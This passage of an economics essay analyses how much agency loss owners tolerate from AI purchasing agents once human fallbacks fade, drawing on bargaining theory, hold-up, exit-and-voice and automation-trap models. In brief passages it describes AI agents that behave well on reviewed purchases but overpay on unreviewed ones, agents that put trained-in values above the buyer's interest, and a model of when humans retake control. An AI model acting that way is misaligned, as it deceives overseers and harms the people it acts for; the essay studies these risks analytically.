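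Uneven adoption is a more promising objection. If some countries automate purchasing ten years later than others, the late adopters will still have experienced buyers when the early adopters discover how much they lose by using agents. A firm that wanted to go back could hire those buyers or send people to learn from them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the late adopters may by then be too poor or too weak to keep resisting automation. That depends on how much they lose by waiting, which neither side has estimated.

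## How a weaker fallback raises the loss a principal will accept

Owners can work out the largest agency loss they should accept from four amounts. Let A be what the work would be worth to them if AI agents did it faithfully, and H what it would be worth if human staff did it. K is the exit cost of moving from agents back to staff, and C is what the owners would get by closing the activity. Each amount is a total over the same period, such as the next five years. H has to allow for buyers who make mistakes and accept gifts, because comparing real agents with ideal people would make going back to staff look too attractive.

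If L is the agency loss, staying with the agents is worth A − L. Leaving is worth either H − K or C, whichever is larger, since the owners will take the better exit. They should stay as long as A − L is at least that much, which gives

tolerated loss = A − max(H − K, C).

Suppose faithful agents would be worth 100 million rupees to the manufacturer and human buyers 90 million. Switching back to human buyers would cost 5 million, and closing would bring in nothing. The owners' best alternative to the agents is therefore worth 85 million, so they will accept an agency loss of up to 15 million.

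Suppose that rivals adopt agents and cut their prices. At the new prices, faithful agents are worth only 40 to the manufacturer, and with human buyers it would lose 20. Switching back also costs more than before, at 30, because the old buyers have found other jobs. Returning to human staff would therefore leave the owners 50 worse off than closing, so closing is now their best exit. They will tolerate a loss of up to 40, the full value of faithful agents. If prices keep falling until A is 10, they will tolerate a loss of up to 10, which is less than they would have tolerated at the start but still the full value of the work.

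Competition therefore has two opposite effects on the loss that owners will tolerate. It raises that loss by making the fallback worse, and lowers it by leaving the owners with less to lose. When A is 10, the owners would close the business over a loss of 12, which they would have accepted in better times. As competition grows, the share they will give up rises from 15 per cent to 100 per cent, but the amount does not always rise.

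A price cut doesn't raise the tolerated loss if it lowers the value of AI buying and human buying by the same amount. If it reduced A and H by 60 each and K stayed at 5, going back would be worth 25 and the tolerated loss would still be 15. In the example, the loss rises to 40 because human buying loses more value than AI buying and because going back has become more expensive. Either change alone would have raised it to 40. With H at 30 and K at 30, going back is worth nothing, and with H at −20 and K at 5, it is worth less than nothing. A firm that could easily return to its old buyers, but had done nothing to make human buying competitive, would therefore still tolerate a loss of 40.

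A firm that can close at no cost will never tolerate a loss greater than A, but a government may have to. Suppose faithful tax-collecting agents would be worth 100 to a government, returning to human staff −50, and ceasing to collect taxes −1,000. The government would then tolerate a loss of up to 150. It would keep agents that did 50 more harm than good, because both ways of stopping are at least as bad.

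The formula covers only what the principal gains and loses. Harm to other people doesn't count unless the law makes the principal pay for it.

### Suppliers that bargain and agents that drift

The tolerated loss is a maximum, and the actual loss may be far below it. How quickly the actual loss grows towards that maximum depends on its cause.

The company that supplies the agents may well notice when a customer has closed its buying office, and can ask for a higher fee at the next renewal. By contrast, a flaw in a purchasing agent's training costs the same whether or not anyone could replace the agent. The agent's behaviour may still drift, as suppliers update the model or as the market moves away from the conditions it was trained for. (A more capable agent might understand its owners' position and exploit it, and would then be more like the supplier.)

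Suppose the manufacturer's owners lose 6 through their agents, and the loss they would tolerate rises from 15 to 40 because the buyers have gone. If the loss comes from a flaw, the owners still lose 6 and may not notice the change. They will find out only if the loss later rises to 25, a level at which they would once have left. If the loss comes from the supplier's fees, they may start paying more straight away, though economists disagree about how much more.

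### What a fallback is worth in bargaining

Suppose the manufacturer and its supplier are dividing a gain of 100 from using the agents, and the supplier gets nothing without a deal. The conventional calculation, based on the work of the mathematician John Nash, treats the manufacturer's fallback as its disagreement point, meaning what it receives if there is no deal. The manufacturer gets the value of its fallback plus half of the rest. With a fallback of 30, it gets 30 plus half of 70, or 65, and with a fallback of 70, it gets 85. Every improvement in the fallback improves the manufacturer's deal, even if it never uses the fallback.

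*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) connected Nash's solution to models in which two parties take turns making offers and have a reason to settle because they are impatient or the talks might break down. In such a model, two equally patient parties who can reply to each other quickly will split the 100 evenly. A manufacturer with a fallback of 30 could threaten to leave, but the supplier can ignore the threat because the manufacturer would be giving up 50 to get 30. With a fallback of 70, the manufacturer would leave rather than accept 50, so the supplier has to offer 70 but has no reason to offer more. Under what economists call the outside option principle, a fallback changes the deal only if its owner would otherwise take it.

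*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) shows that a fallback raises a party's share only if it is worth more than the party would get without it. If the value of a deal is multiplied by δ with each round of delay, the party that makes the first offer gets 1/(1+δ) of the total and the other gets δ/(1+δ). When each round reduces the value by 10 per cent, these shares are about 53 and 47 per cent. A fallback worth 45 per cent of the total then leaves the second party's share unchanged, while one worth 55 per cent raises it to 55.

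They also separate three ways talks can fail. A party can choose to leave, an outside event can end the talks, or the parties can go on arguing forever. A fallback that a party has to choose only sets a minimum on what that party will accept. The disagreement point in Nash's calculation is what the parties would get in the other two cases. In a wage dispute, for example, it is what workers and the employer each receive during the strike. By the same reasoning, a few human buyers who could keep the factory supplied during a contract dispute would improve the manufacturer's position, even if they could never replace the agents permanently.

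The even split assumes that both sides can make offers, but a small customer of a large AI company may only see a price list. If the supplier can make one final offer, a customer with no fallback should accept almost anything. Each rupee that a fallback is worth would then raise the customer's share by a full rupee. The table shows how much of the 100 the customer would get under each assumption.

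| Customer's fallback | Fallback is the disagreement point | Outside option principle | Supplier makes one final offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 65 | 50 | 30 |
| 70 | 85 | 70 | 70 |

A manufacturer that let a fallback of 30 disappear would lose 15, nothing or 30, depending on how it and its supplier bargain. These predictions also depend on details such as when a party can leave. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein assume that a party can leave only after refusing an offer, so the other side always gets a last chance to persuade it to stay. They cite work by the economist Avner Shaked on markets where parties make quick deals by telephone and can leave as soon as the other side refuses an offer. In those markets, a threat to walk out may or may not be believable, and the theory no longer predicts a single result.

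### What people do in experiments

In an early laboratory test, *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) found that the outside option principle predicted deals better than the conventional method.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993), in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, found less support for the theory. They varied the cost of delay, the fallback, the chance that talks would end and who moved first, and the results largely refuted the theory's predictions. Players without a fallback asked for more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. However, behaviour did tend to differ more where the theory predicted larger differences.

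People also respond too little to the size of a fallback that takes effect automatically if talks fail, even though Nash's calculation ought to work in that case. In Anbarci and Feltovich's *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (2017), students earned their fallbacks by turning letters into numbers for five minutes, at 15 pence a word, then bargained in pairs over £10. In theory, an extra pound of fallback should bring its owner 50 pence more and cost the other player 50 pence. The students came close to this only when they could exchange offers freely and one of them had a fallback worth more than half the money. In the same researchers' 2013 study, where no fallback was worth more than 45 per cent of the total, the response was about 60 per cent of the predicted size with free bargaining and about 40 per cent when each player made a single demand. Equal splits seem to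 attract people even when one side could hold out for more.

Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, found that participants in Paris and Tokyo were also drawn to equal division. The 210 participants ran imaginary chicken farms, and each pair had five minutes to agree on how to divide 150 hens. The most common deal divided the earnings equally. Some participants accepted it even when they would have earned more without a deal, but they rarely did so when it meant giving up 62 per cent or more of their fallback. On average, the deals came closest to the most equal division that gives each side at least its fallback, while Nash's solution matched them poorly. Under the closest rule, if the total is 100, a side gets 50 when its fallback is 30 and 70 when its fallback is 70, as it would under the outside option principle.

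The offer a player receives can depend on the other side's fallback, even when in theory it should not. In an ultimatum game, one player makes a single offer and the other accepts or rejects it. *Asymmetric outside options in ultimatum bargaining* (Hennig-Schmidt, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2017) found that both players gradually asked for more as their own fallbacks improved. In theory, a selfish proposer should offer just enough to match the responder's fallback, whatever the proposer's own fallback is. Players were also more likely to end up without a deal when their fallbacks were very unequal.

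A modest fallback can also protect its owner against bluffing. Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, told their subjects that some of the other players were robots that demanded 70 per cent and never accepted less. With no fallback, 45 per cent of the human players opened with the same demand, many of them presumably hoping to pass for robots. When everyone could leave with a third of the total, only 13 per cent opened that way. A third is too little to affect a deal between two ordinary bargainers, but it is more than the 30 per cent a robot offers. A person facing a demand for 70 per cent would therefore leave, so bluffing was no longer worthwhile. In games without robots, the fallback made almost no difference to such demands. Players also left more often than the theory predicted, so the fallback did not make the bargaining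 more efficient overall.

A supplier could use the same tactic on the manufacturer by saying that company policy fixes its prices. Some suppliers mean it, and others may say it because it works on customers who can't buy elsewhere.

Most of these players were students bargaining for small sums with their own money. A purchasing director negotiating for a company may care less about equal splits, so the experiments are better evidence that fallbacks matter than of how much they would matter in a large contract.

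### Hold-up and the standby printing press

A customer can weaken its own bargaining position by adapting to one supplier. Before the manufacturer rebuilds its ordering system around one company's agents, it can choose among several suppliers at little cost. Afterwards, the arrangement is worth more to it than any alternative, and the supplier can try to take the difference by raising its fee. Economists call this hold-up and call the difference an appropriable quasi-rent. If switching would cost the manufacturer 30, the supplier can ask for up to 30 more than its competitors charge.

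Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) described a defence for a publisher that depends on a printing company. As Morita and Servátka (2018) explain in *Investment in Outside Options as Opportunistic Behavior*, the publisher may keep its own standby presses to strengthen its bargaining position. Idle presses produce no extra books, so the money spent on them is wasted from the point of view of the two companies combined. Economists' usual remedy is for one company to buy the other if that costs less than the waste.

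A human buying office that a firm keeps only to frighten its AI supplier is a standby press. The table above shows when it pays. Suppose the office costs 10 and gives the manufacturer a fallback of 30. If the supplier makes one final offer, the office brings the manufacturer 30 and is well worth having. If the two sides bargain as equals under the outside option principle, it brings nothing. (The office may still be worth keeping as insurance against agents that stop working, which is a separate benefit.)

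Morita and Servátka tested whether people resent this kind of preparation. A seller could pay 10 for a fallback of 25, 35 or 65, and a buyer then made one offer for dividing 100. A purely selfish buyer would offer exactly the fallback. Real buyers offered more, but the extra amount shrank as the fallback grew. In a second experiment, a computer sometimes chose for the seller. Comparing offers in the two cases suggested that buyers resented the seller's decision to invest only when the fallback was 65. The researchers note that this resentment may be weaker between managers who act for their firms. A firm that visibly prepares to leave might lose some of its supplier's goodwill, but this seems a minor reason not to prepare.

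Losing an exit that a firm never uses is expensive if the exit was worth more than the firm would otherwise get from the deal, or if the supplier can dictate terms. It also matters if the firm's staff could have kept the work going during a dispute or after the supplier failed, or if their presence discouraged the supplier from bluffing. A firm in none of these positions may pay little or nothing more once those staff have gone. If the agent is faulty but doesn't bargain, the exit has no value until the loss is large enough for the owners to want to use it.

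### Why owners may wait even longer

Owners whose losses have passed the threshold may still be right to wait before leaving, if leaving is expensive to reverse and the losses may change. In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit analysed a firm that can enter or leave a market while the price changes unpredictably, and that cannot recover the cost of entering or leaving. He showed that the firm should enter only at a price clearly above its full cost, and leave only when the price has fallen clearly below its running costs. Between these two prices the firm should stay as it is, whether in the market or out of it. Two identical firms facing the same price may therefore behave differently because of what they did earlier, an effect known as hysteresis.

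The same reasoning applies to a firm considering dropping its agents. Suppose the manufacturer's owners look ten years ahead. Faithful agents would be worth 10 a year more than human buyers, but the actual agents have an agency loss of 14 a year, and switching in either direction costs 30. If the loss were certain to stay at 14, the owners should switch to human buyers, who would be better by 4 a year, or 40 over the ten years, which is more than the cost of switching.

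Suppose that an upgrade due in a year is equally likely to cut the loss to 4 a year or raise it to 24. If the owners leave now, they pay 30 and gain 4 in the first year. If the loss then rises, human buyers will save them 14 a year for nine years, or 126. If it falls, they will pay another 30 to go back to the agents. On average, leaving now gains them 22. If they wait a year instead, they can pay 30 to leave if the loss rises, saving 126, and keep the agents if it falls. Waiting gains them 48 on average. With the same prospects for later years, leaving at once would make sense only if this year's loss exceeded 40.

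Waiting is attractive here because the owners can still leave next year at the same price. They may not be able to if the human buyers are drifting away in the meantime. Suppose going back will cost 130 in a year. Even after bad news, the owners would have to pay 130 to gain 126, so they would stay with the agents whatever happened. Waiting would then be worth nothing, while leaving now would still be worth 22. Owners who wait for more information may therefore miss their last chance to leave.

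### A model of when to take back control

A person supervising a single AI agent faces a smaller version of this decision, possibly many times a day. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) models this decision mathematically. In one mode, a person directs the work on a project with AI help and decides how carefully to check it. In the other, the AI works alone, which is cheaper but riskier. The supervisor controls how urgently to switch between modes and pays a fee for each switch.

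In this model, incidents cluster because each error raises the chance of further errors for a while. For example, an agent that has misread a test may go on to edit the wrong file. Yan and colleagues found some support for this in records of real agents. In 78 coding sessions containing 52 incidents, a model that took account of earlier incidents predicted the timing of new ones better than a model that ignored them. A second set of records, with 9,017 decisions, gave a similar result. Yan and colleagues describe both analyses as exploratory.

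They then trained a program to make the supervisor's decisions in simulated projects. It scored better than leaving either the AI or the person in charge throughout. In projects that began under AI control, the program gave the person control 0.9 per cent of the time when incidents were half as contagious as in the standard case, 46.4 per cent in the standard case, and 73.6 per cent when incidents were one and a half times as contagious.

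The cost of human work had a similarly large effect. As its fixed part rose from three-quarters of the standard level to one and a quarter times that level, human control fell from 76 per cent of the time to 13.7 per cent in projects that began under AI control. Incidents also increased, and the finished work was worse. The program accepted more trouble from the AI because human work had become more expensive, as the formula for the tolerated loss would predict.

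Raising the fee for switching made the program more likely to stay in whichever mode it started in, so people had control for less of the time in projects that began with the AI and more in projects that began with a person. This resembles Dixit's band of inaction and suggests a firm's first choice may matter a good deal if switching is expensive.

The percentages come from simulations, so they are not estimates for real firms. Yan and colleagues assume that a capable person is always ready to take over, at a cost that doesn't rise while the AI is in charge. A firm whose staff are losing their skills would have to count that loss, which would be a reason to give them control more often. The researchers also assume that the supervisor sees each incident as it happens, but the manufacturer's owners learned about forty bad orders at the end of the month. With delays like that, as the researchers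 point out, incidents can pile up before anyone takes over, and steady checking may be worth more than being ready to step in.

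## Complaint and correction when leaving is not possible

Owners who cannot stop using their AI agents can still try to improve them. They can complain to the supplier, rewrite the agents' instructions, replace the managers, or have the agents retrained. If any of this works, the actual agency loss falls, even though the loss they would tolerate stays the same. But a supplier may have little reason to listen to a customer that cannot leave.

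### Hirschman's exit and voice

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how customers and members respond when a firm, organisation or state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or use voice, which he defined as any attempt "to change, rather than escape from, an objectionable state of affairs". Loyalty is an attachment that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice time to work.

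The book grew out of a puzzle about the Nigerian railways. They stayed bad although trucks competed with them, even for peanuts grown some 800 miles from the ports. Hirschman argued that losing revenue did not worry the managers much, because they could draw on public funds. The shippers who cared most about good service, and would have complained loudest, were the first to switch to trucks. He thought shippers might have resisted the railways' faults more if they had had no alternative.

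He drew a wider lesson about what he called the lazy monopoly. Some monopolists would rather have a quiet life than exploit their customers as much as they can, which is what economists usually worry about. A little competition suits these monopolists because it takes away their most demanding customers. One of his examples was the US Post Office, whose fussiest users could turn to the telegraph and telephone.

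The same could happen with AI agents that do purchasing. Suppose one company supplies agents to a hundred manufacturers, and the five largest find that the agents overpay, so they build their own. The supplier loses some revenue, along with the only customers that had enough auditors to prove what was wrong. The other ninety-five might have got better agents if the five largest had also been unable to leave.

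Hirschman argued that people are less willing to complain when they can easily leave, but that the possibility of their leaving makes their complaints more effective. If both claims are right, principals who can't leave will have strong reason to complain but little hope of success.

### A game of complaint

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) turns Hirschman's ideas into a game between a citizen and a government. The game applies equally well to a manufacturer and its AI supplier. Loyalty here means staying and keeping quiet, which people may do because they are powerless, regardless of how they feel.

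Before the game starts, the supplier has taken something worth 1 from the customer, perhaps by raising its fee. The customer then leaves, complains or stays silent. If the customer complains, the supplier either gives back what it took or ignores the complaint. If the supplier ignores the complaint, the customer must again choose whether to leave or stay.

A customer that stays silent gets 0, and one that leaves gets E, which may be negative. Complaining lowers the customer's payoff by c, whatever the result, so a successful complaint leaves the customer with 1 − c. The supplier gains L from keeping the customer. It gets L if it gives the money back, 1 if it keeps the money and the customer leaves, and 1 + L if it keeps both the money and the customer.

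Suppose that the supplier has taken 10 million rupees, complaining costs the manufacturer 2 million, leaving is worth 3 million to it, and the supplier values its custom at 15 million. In the last move of this game, a manufacturer whose complaint has failed would leave, because leaving is worth 3 million more than staying. The supplier would then have only the 10 million it took, while returning the money would keep a customer worth 15 million, so it returns the money. The manufacturer expects this, so it complains and ends up with 8 million, which is more than the 3 million from leaving at once or the zero from staying silent.

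The table changes one or both of the key amounts, in millions of rupees, and leaves the rest alone.

| Value to the customer of leaving | Value to the supplier of keeping the customer | Supplier's response to a complaint | What the customer does | What the customer gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | Gives the money back | Complains | 8 |
| −5 | 15 | Ignores it | Stays silent | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | Ignores it | Leaves | 3 |
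| 9 | 15 | Gives the money back | Leaves | 9 |

Complaint works only if the customer would otherwise leave and the supplier values the customer's business more than the money. In the second row, the supplier needs the customer just as much as before, but it can ignore the complaint because the customer will stay anyway. In the last row, a complaint would succeed, but the customer does better by leaving. *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, an earlier paper by the political scientist Scott Gehlbach, also ties the power of voice to exit. In its model, members' gain from voice is a share of the surplus from avoiding exit.

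Clark and colleagues then let the stronger party decide whether to take anything in the first place. If it depends on a customer who could leave, it takes nothing, and that customer has no need to complain. Customers who are trapped don't bother to complain either, so a supplier that hears no complaints may have satisfied customers or trapped ones. East Germany looked stable for decades while its people could not leave. After Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, East Germans had a way out, and they were soon protesting in large numbers in Leipzig and East Berlin.

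### Faults that nobody intended

The game assumes that the supplier took the money on purpose, whereas Hirschman was thinking of accidental lapses, which managers would want to fix if they knew about them. Clark and colleagues use this difference to explain why Hirschman thought voice was most important where exit is difficult or impossible, while in their model voice achieves nothing there.

AI agents can cause both kinds of loss. If an agent overpays because of a flaw in its training, the agent's supplier gains nothing from it and may welcome a report, since the same flaw could drive away other customers. A locked-in manufacturer can then get a repair without threatening anyone, but it can't count on this if the repair is expensive. If fixing the flaw would cost the supplier 4 million and win it no new business, the supplier is better off ignoring any customer that is sure to stay.

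In *Taking Voice Seriously*, the political scientist Leonard Schoppa makes a broader case for voice. He objects that the game gives both sides full information and a fixed amount to fight over. A ruler who wants to raise the price of water doesn't know how much people will bear, so early signs of protest may be enough to make him stop. Even exploitative rulers want farmers to keep enough seed for next year. He cites research on agricultural societies which found that rulers were more likely to set up councils where it was hard to tell how much tax people could pay.

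This gives a trapped customer only limited protection. A supplier that listens for this reason won't bankrupt its customers, because it wants their fees next year, but it has no reason to take less than the most they can bear.

Schoppa also argues that having no way out helps people to organise. Nobody can do without water, so a sharp rise in its price affects everyone at once, and each person can expect others to join a protest. If leaving is possible but hard, some people leave, others put up with the change, and too few remain to organise. He therefore expects organisations to respond best when leaving is very easy or impossible, and worst in between. His curves illustrate this argument and do not come from data. Much would depend on whether AI customers know they share a problem, and ninety-five manufacturers that each see only their own invoices may never find out.

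### What owners can do

Shareholders can sell their shares even when their firm can't stop using AI agents, but selling doesn't change the agents. If the agency losses are public, they have already lowered the share price, so the seller still bears them. Sales may put pressure on managers, but the managers still have to deal with the same supplier.

Shareholders can also vote. In June 2026, shareholders of the e-commerce company Shopify rejected a proposal on responsible AI, which the board had called a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). Most of them may have agreed with the board, so the vote is not evidence that owners are powerless. Shareholder proposals usually fail, though. Their average support in 2026 was 27.9 per cent, up from earlier years, while the number of proposals fell (Randall 2026, *Shareholder support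 rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low*).

This channel may narrow in the United States. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) would end the federal rule on shareholder proposals and leave them to state law and each company's governing documents. Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment* reported that investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" among the states.

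A board has more power than a shareholders' vote because it can dismiss a manager who lets the agents overpay, even if the firm can't stop using the agents. The threat of dismissal therefore still works on the manager, who will at least fix whatever the firm controls, including the agents' instructions. Even a simple price limit in those instructions can remove much of a loss.

Instructions and retraining differ from anything in Hirschman's book. A railway manager has to want to improve, or fear the consequences of not improving. A developer can change an AI agent's behaviour by training it on better examples, whether or not the agent expects to be replaced. So the result that voice needs a threat doesn't apply to the agent itself. But it is hard to know whether the correction worked, because an agent that has learned to do well on the purchases people review may still overpay on the rest.

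The threat of leaving matters again if someone else has to make the correction. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that pays $350 for a phonograph when another vendor sells the identical model for $300. The agent chooses the more expensive vendor because that vendor has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values in the agent's training. The buyer could tell the agent to ignore vendors' ethics, but only after working out that ethics was the reason, which the buyer may never learn. Otherwise the developer has to make the correction, and the developer may think the agent chose correctly.

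*AI Agents and the Law* points out that companies that deploy an agent can also give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) observes that agents built by profit-making companies do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents, "at least not to their users". That paper and *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* both call for AI agents to be loyal to the people they act for. A legal duty of loyalty would particularly help locked-in customers, because a court can enforce it even when they have no other supplier.

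A firm that runs its own copy of a model and can retrain it depends less on the developer's goodwill. It still needs people who know how to retrain the model and can recognise good purchasing.

### What states can do

A state can seldom give up its functions, so by the logic of the game its suppliers could ignore it. But unlike a customer, a state can change the law, demand documents and impose fines.

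In their basic game, Clark and colleagues leave out any loss that a complaint causes the other side, because that side would bear it whether or not it gave way. A fine for refusing can change the decision, because the other side avoids it by giving way. In the second row of the table, the supplier gets 25 by ignoring the complaint and 15 by giving the money back. A fine of more than 10 for ignoring it would reverse the supplier's decision, even though the customer still cannot leave. A firm can get some of the same protection by writing penalties into its contract before it becomes dependent.

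The fine works only if the state can prove the overcharge and the supplier believes that the state will impose the fine. A state whose tax system runs on one company's agents may hesitate to risk bankrupting the company or driving it out of the country. Still, governments sometimes threaten a supplier with more than lost business, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic. But a penalty can't get a fault repaired if nobody knows how to repair it.

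### Do trapped principals try harder?

Principals who can't leave have a stronger incentive to put effort into correction, and so might end up with better agents. Suppose a set of audits and tests costs the manufacturer 12 million rupees and will cut its losses by 3 million a year. Owners who expect to go back to human buyers in two years would save only 6 million, so they won't pay for it. Owners who are stuck with the agents for ten years would save 30 million.

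Evidence from airlines partly supports the hopeful reading. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, collected nearly four million tweets to or about seven American airlines over two years. They matched the tweets to cities and compared each day's count with the number of the airline's flights that were cancelled or left more than 15 minutes late. Passengers tweeted more on bad days, and the increase was larger in cities where the airline ran a large share of the flights. Airlines were also more likely to reply to customers from those cities. The researchers cite similar work on American telecommunications, where more competitive markets had fewer complaints to the regulator.

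Their explanation is less hopeful than the results. Airlines earn more from each passenger where competition is weak, so they will give up more to keep one. In their model, an airline that values next period's profit at 90 per cent of today's, and has a 10 per cent chance of a lapse each period, would concede up to about 4.7 times what it earns from a passenger in one period. This assumes that the passenger could switch to another airline. If there were only one, the passenger would come "crawling back", and the incentive to concede may disappear. Another limitation is that the data show replies on Twitter, which are easier to provide than punctual flights.

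Index funds are a less encouraging case. They hold shares to match a market index, so they seldom sell because they dislike the management, and in theory this should make them keener to supervise it. Macciocchi, Heath and colleagues, in *Do Index Funds Monitor?*, studied American funds from 2004 to 2017. When management and a leading adviser to shareholders disagreed on a vote, index funds sided with management 55.5 per cent of the time, compared with 46.2 per cent for funds that pick their own shares. The researchers also found no sign that index funds changed firms' policies through private talks. The test is imperfect, because index funds' low fees leave them little money for supervision, and many of them could sell a particular share if they wanted to. A manufacturer that bears all of its own loss has a stronger reason to act.

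*Exit, voice and loyalty* (2000), a review of thirty years of research inspired by the book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, called the results "somewhat disappointing" and blamed the failure to separate different kinds of exit and voice. To learn about AI agents, researchers would need to follow firms that use the same agents and lose their fallback for an unrelated reason, such as the closure of the only local agency that supplies human buyers. They could compare these firms with similar ones that kept a fallback, and record what each spends on correction and how much it loses. Counting complaints would mislead them, because the firms with the most power may not need to complain.

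They should also record losses from flaws and losses from fees separately. If trapped firms spend more on correction and both kinds of loss fall, the hopeful reading is right. If only the losses from flaws fall, trapped firms can repair their agents but can't bargain with their suppliers, as the theory and the airline study together suggest. The comparison should include firms for which going back is expensive but possible. Schoppa would expect suppliers to treat these firms worse than firms that can't go back at all, whereas in Clark and colleagues' game a firm gains nothing from losing its last way out.

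## Whether one firm can return to the old method while its rivals do not

A customer that can't leave its AI supplier has little power over it, so it matters whether the customer really is stuck. Suppose the manufacturer's owners want to go back to human buyers, can find good ones and can pay for the move, but their rivals will go on using agents. Two economic models from 2026 cover a similar decision, but they differ on how much the rivals' choices matter. In both, AI does what firms ask, and the harm comes from lost wages, because people who lose their jobs buy less.

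### Automation that pays whatever rivals do

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) imagine an industry of identical firms whose workers are also their customers. A firm that replaces its workers with AI saves the difference between their wages and the cost of the AI. The workers then spend less, so the whole industry sells less. The firm keeps all the savings but bears only its share of the lost sales.

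Let s be what a firm saves by automating all its work, ℓ the sales that the industry loses as a result, and N the number of firms. In the simplest version of the model, every task is equally easy to automate, and a firm gains s − ℓ/N by automating. This gain doesn't depend on what its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce the firm's sales by the same amount whether or not it automates too. If s is larger than ℓ/N, automating is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rivals do.

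Suppose five firms each earn 20 million rupees a year with human staff. A firm that automates saves 6 million but reduces the industry's sales by 10 million, or 2 million for each firm. The table shows one firm's profit in millions of rupees.

| | The other four keep their staff | The other four automate |
|---|---|---|
| This firm keeps its staff | 20 | 12 |
| This firm automates | 24 | 16 |

The firm earns 4 million more by automating in either column. All five therefore automate and earn 16 million each, although they would each earn 20 million if none did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If one firm goes back to human staff while the others keep automating, its profit falls from 16 million to 12 million, even if its owners understand exactly what has gone wrong.

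Competition makes the result worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage. A monopolist would lose 10 million rupees in sales to save 6 million, so it would keep its staff. With two firms, each bears 5 million of the loss, so automating is narrowly profitable. With a hundred firms, each bears only 100,000.

If some tasks are harder to automate than others, firms automate only part of their work, but more than would maximise their combined profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give an example in which AI costs 30 per cent of a worker's wage, workers spend half their income on the industry's products, and laid-off workers recover 30 per cent of their lost income. With very many firms, each automates twice as much work as would maximise the industry's profits.

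The model contains no unfaithful agents, but they are easy to add. Suppose the agents waste part of the saving in a way that doesn't affect customers' spending. A firm in the example would return to human staff once the waste passed 4 million, whatever its rivals were doing. Rivals' automation makes the firm poorer, but it doesn't make going back less attractive, because the firm has lost those sales either way. By the time the firm has a reason to return, though, it earns 12 million instead of the 20 million that all five could have had.

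Rivals matter more in versions of the model where AI also raises output, because a firm that automates then takes customers from firms that don't. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect: every firm automates to gain market share but ends up with the share it started with. A firm that went back alone would lose market share as well as the savings from automation, so its owners would tolerate a larger agency loss. Falling wages have the opposite effect, since they make people cheaper to rehire, but in the model they reduce the excess automation without ending it.

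The result depends on laid-off workers staying poorer. If they found better-paid jobs, their spending would rise, and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think the evidence from past layoffs suggests that workers do stay poorer, though they accept that AI has not yet displaced people on the scale their argument requires. The result also depends on who buys the product. The manufacturer's purchasing staff probably buy almost nothing that it makes, so ℓ is close to zero for its industry, and it automates only because agents are cheaper.

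### Automation that pays only if rivals automate

*The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) considers law offices, design studios and accountants that serve the same region and already use AI. Each must decide whether to keep a full team of specialists working with AI or let AI take over much of the team's work. Returning to the old method therefore means rebuilding the team, which is a smaller step than giving up AI.

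A team's salaries stay the same whether the firm is busy or not, while AI fees rise and fall with the amount of work. But the team improves the service, so the firm keeps more of each rupee it takes in. A team is therefore worth its salaries only when the market is busy. Demand depends partly on how many other firms are paying salaries that people spend locally.

Suppose a firm with a full team keeps 80 of every 100 rupees in sales after paying for AI, and has a payroll of 50 million. An automated firm keeps only 40 of every 100 rupees but has a payroll of 10 million. If all firms have teams, each sells 110 million a year. If all automate, wages fall by 40 million per firm. Workers would have spent half of that locally, so each firm's sales fall by 20 million, to 90 million. There are so many firms that one firm's choice has no noticeable effect on sales. Profits, in millions, are as follows.

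| | Other firms have teams | Other firms have automated |
|---|---|---|
| This firm has a team | 38 | 22 |
| This firm automates | 34 | 26 |

A firm now does better using the same method as its rivals, whether that is a team or automation. Either arrangement can last, although every firm earns 12 million more when they all have teams than when they have all automated. A firm that rebuilds its team while the others stay automated loses 4 million a year, because it is paying for specialists in a market too small to support them.

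This difference affects how much agency loss the owners will accept. When the other firms have teams, the owners of this one would not automate even with perfectly faithful agents, because doing so would reduce their earnings from 38 million to 34 million. Once the others have automated, the same owners will accept an agency loss of up to 4 million. The change comes entirely from what the rivals have done, since the firm's own agents and specialists are no better or worse than before.

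However, a firm can gain from rebuilding its team before all its rivals do. When half the firms employ teams, sales are 100 million, and a firm earns 30 million with or without a team. When more than half do, a firm without a team earns more by rebuilding one.

The more it costs to rebuild a team, the more rivals must have teams before a firm gains by rebuilding its own. Banerjee and Wang include the costs of recruiting and training people and of restoring the routines that made them useful together. Suppose these costs are equivalent to 2 million a year. A firm will then rebuild only if more than three-quarters of the others have teams, and in a fully automated market its owners will tolerate an agency loss of 6 million instead of 4 million. If rebuilding costs more than 4 million a year, an automated firm won't do it even when every other firm has a team.

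In the full model, firms can reorganise only occasionally, so they must guess what the market will be like until their next chance. With the same number of surviving teams, firms may rebuild because they expect sales to grow or automate because they expect sales to shrink, and either way their actions make the expectation come true. Even a planner in charge of every firm might leave them automated if few teams were left and rebuilding were expensive enough.

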